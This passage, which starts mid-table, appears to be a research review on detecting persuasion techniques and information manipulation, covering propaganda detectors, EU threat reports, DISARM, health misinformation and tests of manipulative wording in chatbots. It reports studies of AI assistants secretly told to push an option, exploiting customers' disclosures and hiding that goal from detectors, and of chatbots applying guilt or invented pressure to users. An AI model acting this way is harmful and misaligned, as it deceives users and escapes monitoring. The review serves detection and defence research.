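| DPO | 28% | 5.3 |
| SFT | 14% | 5.7 |
| ORPO | 10% | 1.8 |

Two annotators read 50 articles from the ORPO version to check whether the training had only taught the model to write propaganda that the classifier could not recognise. One judged 49 of them not to be propaganda, and the other judged all 50 not to be. This is good evidence that recognisable propaganda decreased, but it does not show whether the articles still influence readers or whether the model can still write a fair persuasive leaflet.

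### Differences between detecting models

Volkova, Dupree and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Defense*, tested GPT-4 and several smaller open models on synthetic texts containing 23 persuasion techniques. The models generally did well on appeals to authority, appeals to fear and flag waving. On red herrings, conversation killers and attacks on reputation, several models had F1 scores below 0.20.

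Changes to the prompt had large and inconsistent effects. Adding a description of each technique raised a small Llama 3 model's F1 on whataboutism from 0.11 to 0.70, but lowered Gemma 2's F1 on false dilemma from 1.00 to 0.53. Asking for a confidence score raised Mistral's F1 on appeals to authority from 0.26 to 0.90, but lowered Gemma 2's F1 on name calling from 0.37 to 0.10. Volkova and colleagues suggest combining models with different strengths. Their test had no human-written texts for comparison. The perfect score on false dilemma also suggests some of the synthetic examples were unusually obvious.

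Models also differ in how readily they flag propaganda techniques in human writing. *Unmasking Propaganda* (Creanga, Lihor and Dinu, 2026) tested 17 LLMs, most of them from 2023 to 2025, on identifying 14 of these techniques in news articles. The best, Gemini Flash 2.5, had an F1 of 0.64. When GPT-4.1 also had to explain its answers, its recall rose from 0.71 to 0.95, but its precision fell from 0.54 to 0.37.

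Persuaficial tested only prompted LLMs from 2024 and 2025. A newer study, *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), suggests that fine-tuned detectors can do better when an AI hides its aims. It examined customer service assistants secretly instructed to promote one option. The detectors had to recognise when an assistant used something the customer had disclosed, such as a shortage of money, to push that option. Fine-tuned detectors were 79% accurate from the reply alone, while prompted LLMs, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.6 Flash, averaged at most 62%.

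When the instructions also told open-source assistants to hide their goal, the share of replies that pushed the option fell from 54.1% to 26.2%, leaving less persuasion to detect. The same may be true of Persuaficial's subtle rewrites. The fine-tuned detectors still recognised exploitation in the remaining cases, ranking an exploitative reply above a non-exploitative reply that also pushed the option about 89% to 90% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They were much worse at telling whether a push came from a secret instruction or from the model's own preference (53% to 61%), although training on examples with hidden goals raised the lower figure to 84%. Two LLM judges supplied the labels, so the study cannot count pressure too subtle for either to recognise. Their labels closely matched those of human annotators.

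## Persuasive wording and information manipulation

Information manipulation is an organised, deceptive effort to shape what the public believes, even if some or all of its statements are true. Analysts look for false content, manipulative wording, and deceptive behaviour such as fake identities, hidden sponsorship and secret coordination. Any of the three can occur without the others, as in the invented examples below.

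| Example | False content | Deceptive behaviour | Manipulative wording | Information manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man calmly posts under his own name that a flood was staged, and believes it | Yes | No | No | No |
| A candidate gives accurate crime figures, then tells voters they will have blood on their hands if they stay at home | No | No | Yes | No |
| A company secretly runs 300 fake local accounts that share an accurate, calm article about a factory closure | No | Yes | No | Yes |
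| A ministry has its embassies openly repeat, in sober language, a claim that it knows is false | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The answer in the last column depends on who is behind the message, what they know and whether they are working together, never on the wording. A detector that reads only the text has little evidence about these three things.

### Why analysts look at behaviour

*Actors, Behaviors, Content* (François, 2019) divided online deception into manipulative actors, deceptive behaviour and harmful content. Governments had focused on content, probably because anyone can see it, while technology companies had mostly come to focus on behaviour. When Facebook removed 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines in March 2019, it said it did so "based on their behavior, not the content they posted". The people running them had used fake accounts and coordinated with one another.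 Later analysis also found hate speech and doctored photographs of politicians in wheelchairs, which Facebook had not needed as evidence for the removal.

In *Beyond Disinformation*, Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues (2026) recommend combining several kinds of evidence to identify a deliberate campaign: careless or misleading content, inauthentic accounts, coordination, and a failure to disclose any of this. They argue that poor content alone rarely establishes such a campaign, because selective and poorly supported claims are common in mainstream debate. Behaviour can also be misleading, since thousands of people may post about the same event at once without any plan, and a dissident under a totalitarian regime has good reason to stay anonymous. Malkamäki and colleagues distinguish hiding one's identity from pretending to be someone else.

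### The EU's definition and threat reports

The European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, defines foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI) as a "mostly non-illegal pattern of behaviour" that threatens or could harm values, procedures and political processes. The behaviour must be manipulative, intentional and coordinated, and can come from states, other groups or their proxies. The definition does not mention whether the information is true. In its first threat report, the EEAS (2023) defined disinformation separately, as false or misleading information that people spread for profit or to deceive, and that may cause public harm.

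Like foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI), an election campaign is intentional and coordinated, and its opponents may well think it threatens their values. The definition of FIMI therefore relies on the word "manipulative" to distinguish it from ordinary politics, but doesn't explain what the word means. The EEAS glossary helps by requiring an intent to deceive for each incident.

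The EEAS's fourth and latest threat report (2026) covers 540 incidents in 2025, involving about 10,500 websites and social media channels. The EEAS attributes 29% of the incidents to Russia and 6% to China. It does not attribute the other 65% to anyone, but says they show signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese networks. Incidents involving AI rose from 41 in 2024 to 147 in 2025. Most of the long-running operations attracted little genuine engagement. The exception was Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation that spreads invented scandals through staged videos and fake news sites.

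The report says attacks became more frequent in 2025, but its incident counts cannot show this. The second report, by the EEAS (2024), covered 750 incidents in a year. The third covered just over 500 incidents and 38,000 channels, according to the Irish Examiner's *Disinformation by hostile states a 'threat to democracies'*. These totals depend on what the EEAS monitors, and it describes its data as a selective sample. For example, 88% of the recorded content was on X, partly because X's data is easier to obtain.

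### The DISARM framework

DISARM (Disinformation Analysis and Risk Management) is a free, shared vocabulary for describing influence operations. Volunteers launched it in 2019 under the name AMITT, borrowing from how cybersecurity analysts describe computer attacks. It divides an operation into four phases (plan, prepare, execute and assess). Each phase contains tactics (the operators' goals), and each tactic contains techniques (ways to reach that goal). A technique is usually an action, such as impersonating a news outlet, rather than a persuasion technique such as appeal to fear.

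Each entry has a number, so analysts can compare cases without translating every text. According to the DISARM Foundation's *DISARM Framework*, this helped World Health Organization teams coordinate across languages when countering anti-vaccination campaigns in Europe. The EEAS also records incidents in STIX, a data format from cybersecurity that links each operator, channel, target and technique.

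Describing an operation in phases can show where to stop it. In 2021, a marketing company asked online influencers to present allegations against Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine as their own opinions, without disclosing that it was paying them. It also asked them to cite a network of fake news and lifestyle websites that already carried the allegations. Some influencers published the requests instead, and the EEAS thinks this kept many people from seeing the campaign. A persuasion detector could not have discovered the payments, though it could have analysed the websites.

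### What technique detection adds

Detecting persuasion techniques is still useful to people who monitor campaigns, because it works before a fact-check exists. A fact-checker has to find evidence about a claim, which can take days, while a detector needs only the text. For example, a journalist could use the highlighting tool in *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* to decide which sentences of a new article to check first.

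Technique detection also covers text that misleads without a clear falsehood. *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard et al., 2026) studied 2,646 French articles from fake news sites linked to Storm-1516. One article says that President Macron's government ignored thefts of expensive bicycles and so worsened "an already critical economic situation". A fact-checker might confirm the thefts, but the article misleads by exaggerating their effect on the economy. A technique detector could flag that exaggeration.

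Researchers can also use labels to compare large groups of texts. In *A Cross-Domain Study of the Use of Persuasion Techniques in Online Disinformation*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2024) applied a classifier for 16 techniques to disinformation on several subjects and found that the mix of techniques differed by subject. Such a comparison can mislead if the classifier partly responds to the subject itself, and a larger sample will not correct that.

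Icard and colleagues used word lists and counts of quoted sentences to compare their articles with 2,385 mainstream articles on similar topics from the same year.

| Measure | Mainstream press | Fake news sites |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sentences containing a quotation | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Subjectivity score | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Objectivity score | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Articles sharing over half their sentences with another article | 2.5% | about 10% |

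The fake sites quoted people much less often than the mainstream sources did, but the difference in subjectivity was small. These results do not isolate the effect of propaganda, because the mainstream articles came from 12 sources and had human authors, while the fake sites' articles came from 84 websites and were probably written by AI.

The clearest evidence of manipulation was an AI model's report, accidentally left in a published article, on how it had followed ten instructions. They included rewriting an existing article in French, removing mentions of other media, condemning Macron and the Ukrainian president, and presenting Putin positively. Icard and colleagues found other traces of AI instructions or output errors on 50 of the 84 sites, although they did not check their automatic search against human labels. The ten instructions help to explain the article's style, but readers could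 not have worked them out from the style alone.

### A monitoring pipeline

Schneider, Steuber and Dreo Rodosek (2026), in *LLM-based Detection of Manipulative Political Narratives*, built a system to find manipulative storylines in social media posts, most of them in German. It works as follows:

1. **Collection.** The researchers gathered 1,255,895 posts from X, Reddit and Telegram. For X, they searched for the names of members of the German parliament in the two months before the February 2025 election. For Telegram, they joined 219 groups.
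2. **Labelling.** An LLM reads each post and decides whether it contains part of a manipulative narrative. Its prompt describes themes from known campaigns, such as sanctions ruining the economy. It also tells the model not to flag ordinary criticism of the government, doubts about policy or personal money worries.
3. **Grouping.** Another model turns each flagged post into a vector, placing posts with similar storylines close together. A clustering program then finds dense groups and sets aside the rest, about 30% of the flagged posts. This produced 41 groups.
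4. **Naming.** A larger LLM writes a one-sentence summary of each group's storyline. The largest group, with 15,379 posts, claims that the government deliberately endangers German children by letting in violent migrants and covering up their crimes.
5. **Human review.** A person checked a sample of the labels from the second step.

The themes in the second step are broader than persuasion techniques, but a technique classifier could be used at the same point in the pipeline. Schneider and colleagues chose a model that uses only 10 billion of its 122 billion parameters at a time, to make it practical to process more than a million posts. Boiko and Danylov found that large reasoning models often give diminishing returns on high-volume work, compared with lighter models.

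For the review, one person judged 100 flagged and 100 unflagged posts without seeing the model's answers. Precision was 0.66 and recall was 0.92, which imply that 66 of the flagged posts and 6 of the unflagged ones were manipulative. The recall figure is misleading because flagged posts made up half of the sample but a much smaller share of the full collection. Schneider and colleagues mention a tenth of all posts when discussing the size of the filtered data. If the model flagged that share, then of every 1,000 posts it would correctly flag 66 and miss 54 manipulative ones (6% of the remaining 900), so recall would be about 0.55. This estimate is rough because it rests on only six missed posts. The reviewer also replaced posts that were too ambiguous to judge, which made the test easier.

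One false alarm was a post whose writer promised to vote for a party only if it supported "#Remigration", a slogan for sending migrants back. The model linked the slogan to a known campaign theme, but the reviewer thought the post could equally be one citizen's private opinion. When the reviewer later saw the model's explanations, 95.5% of them seemed sound, so a plausible explanation is weak evidence that a label is right.

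Schneider and colleagues expect the grouping step to discard most false alarms, since isolated posts do not form dense groups. However, they report precision only for the step before grouping, and thousands of sincere people repeating a popular slogan would also form a dense group. The summaries may also make the posts sound more sinister than they are, because the researchers instructed the model to name an enemy and a "manipulative angle". An analyst would still need evidence about the accounts before calling any of the 41 groups a campaign. The groups are also a poor basis for comparing political parties, since the Telegram posts came mostly from right-wing conspiracy groups.

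The EEAS instead starts by monitoring channels that its analysts already associate with a foreign state. The analysts then select the incidents that matter most, collect evidence on how the channels worked together, and share the results. Starting from known channels gives them evidence of behaviour early, but makes it harder to discover a network with no links to those channels. Technique labels would be most useful to them when selecting incidents, because they have more material than they can read at that step.

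### False alarms when cases are rare

Suppose that 200 of 10,000 posts are manipulative. A detector finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Not manipulative | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,160 | 8,840 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 1,160 flags are right, or about 16%. The detector makes mistakes on just a tenth of the ordinary posts, but there are 49 times as many ordinary posts as manipulative ones. In general, if a share *p* of posts is manipulative, *r* is recall and *f* is the share of other posts that the detector wrongly flags:

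precision = p × r ÷ (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

The same detector's flags would be correct 90% of the time if half of all posts were manipulative, 50% of the time if 10% were, and about 1% of the time if 0.1% were. A test set with equal numbers of manipulative and non-manipulative posts can therefore make a detector look far more reliable than it will be in use. The 10% false alarm rate may also be optimistic, because in the Persuaficial tests described earlier, even the most cautious LLM flagged 23% of the human-written news texts that annotators had labelled as not persuasive.

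If a platform automatically removed every flagged post, it would delete 980 legitimate posts and 180 manipulative ones, and miss another 20 manipulative posts. For 95% of removals to be correct, a detector that finds 90% of manipulative posts could wrongly flag only about one in every 1,000 legitimate ones. No detector described so far comes close to this accuracy on realistic text.

The same detector is much more useful for triage, where reviewers use its flags only to choose what to read first. They could find 180 of the 200 manipulative posts by reading the 1,160 flagged posts instead of all 10,000. If they read 1,160 posts at random, they would find about 23.

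Evidence about behaviour can narrow the search further. Suppose a second check looks for fake or coordinated accounts behind the flagged posts, and also keeps 90% of the manipulative posts and 10% of the others. That leaves 162 manipulative posts and 98 others, so 62% of the remaining flags are correct. That share is still too low for automatic removal, but people would have only 260 posts to investigate. The gain would be smaller if both checks made the same mistakes, for example by flagging sincere activists who post often and angrily.

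### The free-speech objection

Ordinary politicians also frighten voters, repeat slogans and attack their opponents' reputations. In the Slavic corpus described earlier, 46% of the Polish sentences, taken from debates on controversial topics, contain at least one persuasion technique. *Towards Detecting Persuasion on Social Media* (2025) used a technique classifier to study political advertising, a normal part of elections. A rule against these techniques would therefore restrict much legitimate argument. François warns that much of the speech governments consider harmful is protected under human rights law, and that regulating content could further weaken that protection.

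The usual reply is that authorities should act against deceptive conduct and leave opinions alone. The EEAS says that EU sanctions target the people, money and services behind an operation and "do not regulate content creation or criminalise speech". EU DisinfoLab (2024), a research organisation, similarly recommends necessary and proportionate measures against specific illicit operations rather than against disinformation in general. California's "Bot Law" also regulates conduct. It forbids using a bot to influence a vote while misleading people about its artificial identity, but it does not restrict how emotional the bot's message can be. Someone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

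This answers the objection well as long as nobody faces a penalty for wording alone, but less well if the authorities use wording to decide whom to investigate. A detector trained on the themes of Russian campaigns will flag citizens who independently hold similar views, like the voter who wanted "#Remigration". A fairer system would require separate evidence of fake identities, hidden payment or secret coordination before anyone restricts an account. It would also apply the same tests to governments, in line with Malkamäki and colleagues' view that official claims deserve as much scrutiny as any others.

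The EEAS recommends keeping the analysis of threats separate from decisions about how to respond. For example, analysts may find that an operation depends on anonymous accounts, but someone else should decide whether restricting anonymity is a proportionate response. The DISARM Foundation is similarly cautious about its list of possible responses, which includes censorship because volunteers recorded what governments do. The foundation is developing an alternative based on democratic values.

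Rules about behaviour can also harm people who have done nothing wrong, such as campaigners who post the same message on the same day. François therefore says platforms should explain which rules they apply and how they detect violations, notify users they act against, and say whether those users can appeal.

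## Persuasion strategies in health misinformation

Much health misinformation has no organised campaign behind it. A parent may share a false claim about a vaccine because it frightened them, so a search for fake accounts or hidden payments would miss it. *Online COVID-19 Misinformation and Infodemic Governance During the Peak Pandemic Period* (Liu and Yue, 2026) defines misinformation as false or misleading information, whether or not anyone means to deceive. To learn why such claims appeal to people, some researchers label them by persuasion strategy, such as telling a personal story or attacking drug companies.

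### Twelve groups of strategies

Peng, Lim and Meng searched four databases for peer-reviewed studies from 2011 to 2021 that discussed persuasive strategies in online health misinformation. They found 1,700 articles, of which 58 met their criteria. They extracted 258 strategies from those 58 and sorted 225 of them into 12 groups by similarity. The table shortens the descriptions in *Navigating persuasive strategies in online health misinformation* (Peng, Meng and Issaka, 2024). The examples, all arguing against the measles vaccine, are invented.

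| Group | What the message does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed narrative | Makes up a story with vivid particulars | "At 9.40 the nurse opened an unlabelled vial. By noon the whole ward had a fever." |
| Personal experience | Treats an anecdote as evidence | "My son had the vaccine in May and stopped talking in June." |
| Distrust of government and drug companies | Suggests that they act for money | "They get paid for every dose, so of course they call it safe." |
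| Politicisation | Appeals to ideology, religion or group loyalty | "People who love freedom don't let the state inject their children." |
| Uncertainty and risk | Casts doubt on a treatment in tentative words | "Nobody knows what this might do to her in 30 years." |
| Attacks on science | Uses science's limits to dismiss it | "Doctors used to recommend cigarettes, too." |
| Misuse of evidence | Takes findings out of context | "Most children who fell ill in one outbreak had been vaccinated." (Nearly all the local children had been.) |
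| Rhetorical tricks | Exaggerates, omits facts or creates a false balance | "Experts are split on whether it works." |
| Biased reasoning | Reaches a conclusion through a fallacy | "Autism diagnoses rose as vaccination rose, so one causes the other." |
| Emotional appeals | Offers feelings in place of facts | "Imagine holding her hand as she slips away." |
| Distinctive language | Uses capitals or first-person pronouns, for example | "I am BEGGING you, do NOT let them do this" |
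| Appearance of legitimacy | Borrows signs of credibility | "The Institute for Natural Immunity has confirmed the danger." |

These groups mix several kinds of feature. Distrust of drug companies is part of what a message claims, an emotional appeal is a way of persuading, and capital letters are a matter of style. Some groups, such as misuse of evidence, also require a fact-check.

The review covers only misinformation, so it does not show how much less common these strategies are in accurate health information. Accurate campaigns also use personal stories and fear, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that misinformation and accurate information share persuasive techniques.

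Readers can also react to the same strategy in opposite ways. In the 2024 study, 29 adults aged 50 or over read six articles, four of them false, and said what they were thinking as they read. In one article, the writer cited a reading from an inherited Geiger counter as evidence that pet food was radioactive. One participant found the reading convincing, while another doubted such an old device. Another article claimed that cashews work as well as Prozac and accused "big pharma" of hiding this. That accusation persuaded one man more than anything else in the article, but it made another much more sceptical. The sample is too small to show how common each reaction is.

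### Arguments, techniques and attitudes

Another approach is to classify anti-vaccination arguments by the attitude that motivates them. *Taxonomy of fallacious arguments against vaccination* (Fasce, Schmid and colleagues, 2021) uses three levels. An argument gives reasons for a conclusion, a theme is a set of arguments with a shared meaning, and an attitude root is the belief, ideology, fear or identity that makes someone want to reject the scientific consensus. The table lists the 11 roots, each with a typical argument.

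| Attitude root | Typical argument |
|---|---|
| Conspiracist ideation | Powerful people are using vaccines to reduce the population. |
| Distrust | Politicians and doctors have something to gain from vaccination. |
| Unwarranted beliefs | Vaccines overwhelm a baby's immune system. |
| Worldview and politics | This government has no business running a vaccination campaign. |
| Religious concerns | The vaccine contains ingredients from pigs. |
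| Moral concerns | The developers used cell lines that came from a foetus. |
| Fears and phobias | The vaccine causes autism or cancer. |
| Distorted risk perception | The disease is too mild to need a vaccine. |
| Selfishness | I'm safe if everyone else gets vaccinated. |
| Epistemic relativism | My own way of knowing is as valid as a scientist's. |
| Reactance | Nobody can tell me what to put in my body. |

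Someone might write, "My neighbour's son stopped talking a week after his measles vaccine, and the company will never admit why." The argument is that the vaccine caused the boy's symptoms, since they came after it. The technique is an anecdote, which a supporter of vaccination could also use ("My neighbour's son went deaf after measles"). The writer's attitude might be fear of side effects, distrust of companies or a belief in conspiracies. A detector can find the anecdote in the text, but any label it gives the attitude is a guess about the writer.

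Fasce and colleagues also separate arguments from rhetorical devices such as irony and hyperbole, which make an argument more compelling but give no reason to believe it. A fallacy is an argument with faulty reasoning. For example, "Thousands of people have died after being vaccinated" may be true, but it doesn't show that vaccination caused the deaths, since thousands also die after drinking a glass of water. Other arguments reason correctly from a false premise, so a program that detects only fallacies would miss them. Distrust can also come from experience, such as discrimination, so it is a poor sign that a claim is false.

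The team later published a version of the taxonomy in *Nature Human Behaviour*. *Attitude roots and psychological traits of anti-vaccination argument endorsement*, the team's own summary, reports that the taxonomy draws on 152 papers and more than 2,000 arguments, and that a language-processing program could predict the attitude roots in 582 false claims about vaccines. The 2021 report describes its program's predictions only as better than chance, which is a low standard. The taxonomy is probably more useful to a nurse, who can ask a patient what worries them, than to a program that has only one sentence to work from.

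Hughes, White and colleagues (2021), in *Cultural Variance in Reception and Interpretation of Social Media COVID-19 Disinformation*, separate what a message claims from how it persuades. Their codebook for French-language posts lists 25 recurring narratives and 24 rhetorical strategies. They built it to support public health campaigns and had regional experts consider how readers in France, Africa and the Caribbean might interpret the same message differently.

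### Vaccine supporters and opponents

People who defend vaccines use many of the same appeals as people who attack them. Gallagher and Lawrence (2020), in *Rhetorical Appeals and Tactics in New York Times Comments About Vaccines*, collected 1,101 reader comments that mentioned vaccines between May and August 2015. Each researcher independently judged whether a comment was for or against vaccines. They excluded 240 comments they disagreed on and 53 that took neither side, which left 602 in favour and 206 against.

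Both sides appealed to children, science and risk, but drew opposite conclusions. Supporters wanted to protect children from disease, and opponents from vaccines. Supporters urged readers to trust scientists, while opponents cited discredited research or pointed out that science can be wrong. The table shows how often each side used some tactics, calculated from the researchers' counts.

| Tactic | Supporters | Opponents |
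|---|---|---|
| Addressing the other side by name or as "you" | 21% | 8% |
| Personal attacks | 13% | 3% |
| Linking to evidence | 6% | 10% |
| Telling others to do their research | 3% | 5% |

Opponents linked to evidence slightly more often than supporters did, but usually to commercial websites rather than the government ones supporters usually chose. The two groups differed most clearly in what they said. For example, 27% of opponents' comments expressed scepticism about institutions, and 16% complained about money in the drug industry.

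These comments are old and come from a moderated newspaper site whose readers mostly favour vaccines, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. The study also compares two sides of a debate rather than true and false claims. Its "anti-vaccine" group includes people who only wanted to discuss the spacing of doses with a doctor.

### Inferring misinformation from wording

A detector that treated personal attacks as a sign of misinformation would flag supporters' comments almost four times as often as opponents'. One that looked for fear and distrust would flag a parent who writes, "I'm scared of side effects and I don't trust drug companies." Liu and Yue would not count this comment as misinformation, because they exclude opinions, personal experiences, fears and hesitancy that contain no false or misleading factual claim.

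Persuasion labels can still help when a program combines them with other evidence. In *PCoT*, Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues (2025) had an LLM identify which of the six technique groups described earlier appear in a text and explain its answers. In a second prompt, they gave the LLM this analysis and asked whether the text was disinformation. Across five LLMs and five datasets, two of them about Covid-19, the average F1 rose from 0.71 to 0.82.

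The presence of persuasion is weak evidence that a text is disinformation. The LLMs found at least one group of persuasion techniques in 92% of the disinformation texts and 72% of the credible ones. If a third of all texts were disinformation, as in the study's two new datasets, and a detector flagged every text that contained persuasion, 39% of its flags would be correct, compared with 33% if it flagged every text.

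The type of persuasion is more informative. Attacks on reputation, simplification, distraction and manipulative wording were more common in disinformation than in other texts, while justification and calls to action were about equally common in both. But LLMs assigned these labels, and they might label more persuasion in a text whose claims look false.

The method's average F1 was only 0.39 on texts in which the LLMs found no persuasion, compared with 0.85 on the other texts. Part of this gap is probably because disinformation is rarer among texts without persuasion, which lowers F1. Modzelewski and colleagues conclude that fact-checking matters more for such texts. The plain but false message about measles and autism in the opening section is one such text.

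### Social listening and the HIPE framework

Social listening means monitoring public discussion to learn what people are saying about a topic. Health agencies use it to find out which concerns they need to address. Desens, Walling and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Case Study Analysis*, describe how two Covid-19 vaccination campaigns used the Health Information Persuasion Exploration (HIPE) framework, which has four phases:

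1. Detect: software collects posts, identifies common narratives and the persuasion tactics in them, and checks for artificial amplification.
2. Analyse: staff combine the results with information about the community, such as its beliefs, languages and access to clinics.
3. Design: they write messages for that community and choose who should deliver them.
4. Evaluate: they check whether the response worked and revise it.

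In Miami-Dade County, Florida, a campaign for Black and Haitian church communities drew on 48,400 posts from July to September 2021. The main narratives concerned vaccines for schoolchildren (34%), compulsory vaccination (28%) and religion (15%). The campaign worked through local pastors. In California's Central Valley, a campaign for farmworker families drew on 753,000 posts from February to June 2022. The main narratives there were that mandates threaten freedom (32%), that vaccines have harmful effects (29%) and that vaccines are part of a conspiracy (23%), and religion was not prominent.

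Public posts gave an incomplete picture of both communities. In Miami-Dade, 58% of the posts came from Twitter, as did 94% in the Central Valley, and the software could not read WhatsApp, which many residents used. Church members in Miami-Dade reported misleading claims through an app. Health workers in the Central Valley did not use a similar channel, but during a session to test messages, they described what they had heard.

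The Miami-Dade campaign gave more than 850 vaccinations, against a goal of 800. In the two Central Valley counties, vaccination rates among children aged 5 to 11 rose by about 20% and 14%. These results do not show that persuasion detection helped, because neither campaign had a randomised comparison group and both involved extensive outreach, such as mobile vaccination events or door-to-door visits. Most of the narratives that guided the campaigns are topics, which an agency could identify without a persuasion detector. One of the Miami-Dade narratives, that new variants were emerging, was true.

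Liu and Yue reviewed 100 studies, published between 2020 and 2022, of Covid-19 misinformation on social media. The studies relied heavily on text from Twitter (now X). Far more of them detected or described misinformation than tested a response to it.

### Automatic methods on health text

Programs can detect health misinformation very accurately when the test texts resemble their training data. In *Intervention in Health Misinformation Using Large Language Models for Automated Detection*, Malek, Griffin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned BERT, a transformer from 2018, on two collections of true and false Covid-19 texts. It was 98% accurate on held-out texts from the same collections. Malek and colleagues did not test it on live social media, where topics change and misinformation is probably less common than in those collections.

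They also prompted GPT-4 to sort false claims into 13 themes, such as vaccines, home remedies and lockdowns. It chose the right theme for 82% of 130 claims. The system then returns a prepared response, which warns that the text may contain misinformation about, for example, vaccine safety, but does not explain what is wrong with the claim. Themes are different from persuasion techniques, so the 82% does not measure how well GPT-4 could identify the 12 groups of strategies.

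Many health projects instead detect stance, meaning whether a post supports or opposes vaccination. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced public health surveillance*, a 2025 review, describes a test in which LLMs labelled the stance of 1,000 tweets better than crowd workers. Every method did worse on tweets that divided the experts. An angry tone can also cause labelling errors. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Sentiment Analysis and Hesitancy Analysis* gives the example of a post that says the measles vaccine works but attacks the Covid-19 vaccine and accuses someone of spreading fear. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 wrongly labelled the post as negative about the measles vaccine, while GPT-4 and a Claude 3 model labelled it correctly. Accuracy can also decline as online discussion changes, and *Beyond Accuracy* notes that regular retraining is costly.

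### Health misinformation written by AI

AI can remove many of the stylistic signs that a detector might rely on, such as capital letters and angry language. Malek and colleagues note that AI-written misinformation often has the formal style of World Health Organization posts. Their classifier, trained on both formal and informal text, misclassified 15 of 500 AI-written texts, compared with 27 for an earlier model. The test appears to contain only misinformation, so it does not show how often the classifier would flag accurate AI-written advice.

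AI can also produce several of the 12 strategies on request. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes tests in which models tailored false health claims to different groups and added scientific-looking citations and invented testimonials from patients or doctors. It also covers an experiment in which 697 people believed false tweets by GPT-3 more often than false tweets by humans. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026) reports an experiment with 405 people in which false medical information seemed more credible when it was presented as a chatbot answer or forum post.

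Some AI-written misinformation has recognisable wording. *Beyond Belief* (2026) compared neutral and false paragraphs that two small models wrote on the same five topics. Vague phrases such as "some experts" and "in recent months" appeared about 0.9 to 1.7 times per false paragraph and never in the neutral ones. Such phrases are unlikely to be a reliable sign, because a user can ask the model for names, dates and citations.

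A formal medical style can mislead LLMs as well as people. In a 2026 test of 20 models, false claims in realistic hospital discharge notes misled the models more often than those in social media conversations, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* calls this use of medical language "clinical language shielding". An LLM judge may therefore be least reliable when false claims look the most professional.

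Social listening also misses what chatbots tell people in private. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) report in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that about a third of US adults were using AI for health information by March 2026. They describe a man who consulted ChatGPT about cutting chloride from his diet, replaced table salt with sodium bromide and ended up in hospital with bromide poisoning. His doctors could not retrieve the conversation, so they never learned exactly what the chatbot had told him. DeVerna and colleagues recommend giving users a right to their own records and collecting reports of harmful exchanges, as is done for drug side effects.

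## Measuring manipulative wording in AI systems

Health agencies cannot see what chatbots tell people in private, but researchers can test the chatbots. Many of these tests measure propensity, which is how often an AI system uses manipulative cues under stated conditions. If a chatbot invents a deadline or makes the user feel guilty in 30 of 200 test replies, its propensity in that test is 15%. The conditions matter because the same chatbot might do this far more often when its instructions tell it to close a sale. Propensity differs from efficacy, which is how much a conversation changes what people believe or do.

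### Three questions about an AI system

Suppose that a bank uses a chatbot to answer questions about savings. Researchers could test it in three ways.

| Question | Instructions to the chatbot | What a "yes" shows |
|---|---|---|
| Will it persuade when asked? | "Convince this customer to open an account." | It is willing to persuade, perhaps with sound arguments |
| Does it manipulate when given a goal? | "Get as many customers as possible to open an account." | It chooses manipulative means by itself |
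| Does it manipulate unprompted? | None beyond answering the customer | It manipulates even when nobody has given it a reason to |

An AI system's willingness to persuade is a problem mainly when the aim is harmful, since making an honest argument is also persuasion. Unprompted manipulation matters most to ordinary users, but it is hard to test because questions designed to provoke manipulation influence the result.

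### Why conversations are harder to label than articles

An annotator can read an article as a finished whole, but in a conversation each reply responds to the user, and pressure can build over several turns. A chatbot might say, "Your father worked hard for that money", and ask five messages later, "What would he say if he saw it sitting there?" The first message sounds like sympathy on its own, so an annotator who sees one message at a time could miss that the two together appeal to guilt.

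The measured propensity also depends on whether the annotator counts replies or conversations. If 2% of a chatbot's replies contain a manipulative cue, and such replies occur independently, a conversation with 20 replies has a 33% chance of containing at least one.

The length of the test conversation also affects how much manipulation is measured. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that models tended to blur definitions early in a conversation, invent facts and authorities in the middle, and apply emotional pressure towards the end. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) found that attempts to persuade became less common over ten turns, as conversations drifted off topic or turned into flattery. A test of a single reply would miss the late pressure, and an average over ten turns would understate how common the early attempts were.

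### Labelled conversations between people

One of the first datasets of manipulative conversations came from film scripts. For *MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), students labelled 4,000 dialogues for 11 techniques, such as feigning innocence or playing the victim, and five vulnerabilities, such as low self-esteem. Three students read each dialogue, and their agreement on whether it was manipulative was 0.596 by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators).

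LLMs of the time did badly on these dialogues. Of the 899 that all three annotators considered harmless, GPT-4 Turbo flagged 312 as manipulative and Llama 2 13B flagged 879. Wang and colleagues found that GPT models often mistook rudeness for manipulation. On the test set, a program that always answered "manipulative" would have been right about 69% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo was right 66% of the time without examples and 72% with three. Fine-tuning raised Llama 2 to 77%.

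The dataset defines mental manipulation as using language to influence, alter or control someone's psychological state or perception for the manipulator's benefit. The definition doesn't require the manipulator to weaken the other person's reasoning, so it could include a job applicant who makes a good impression by answering honestly. A detector trained on these labels may therefore learn a broader concept of manipulation than an AI evaluator needs.

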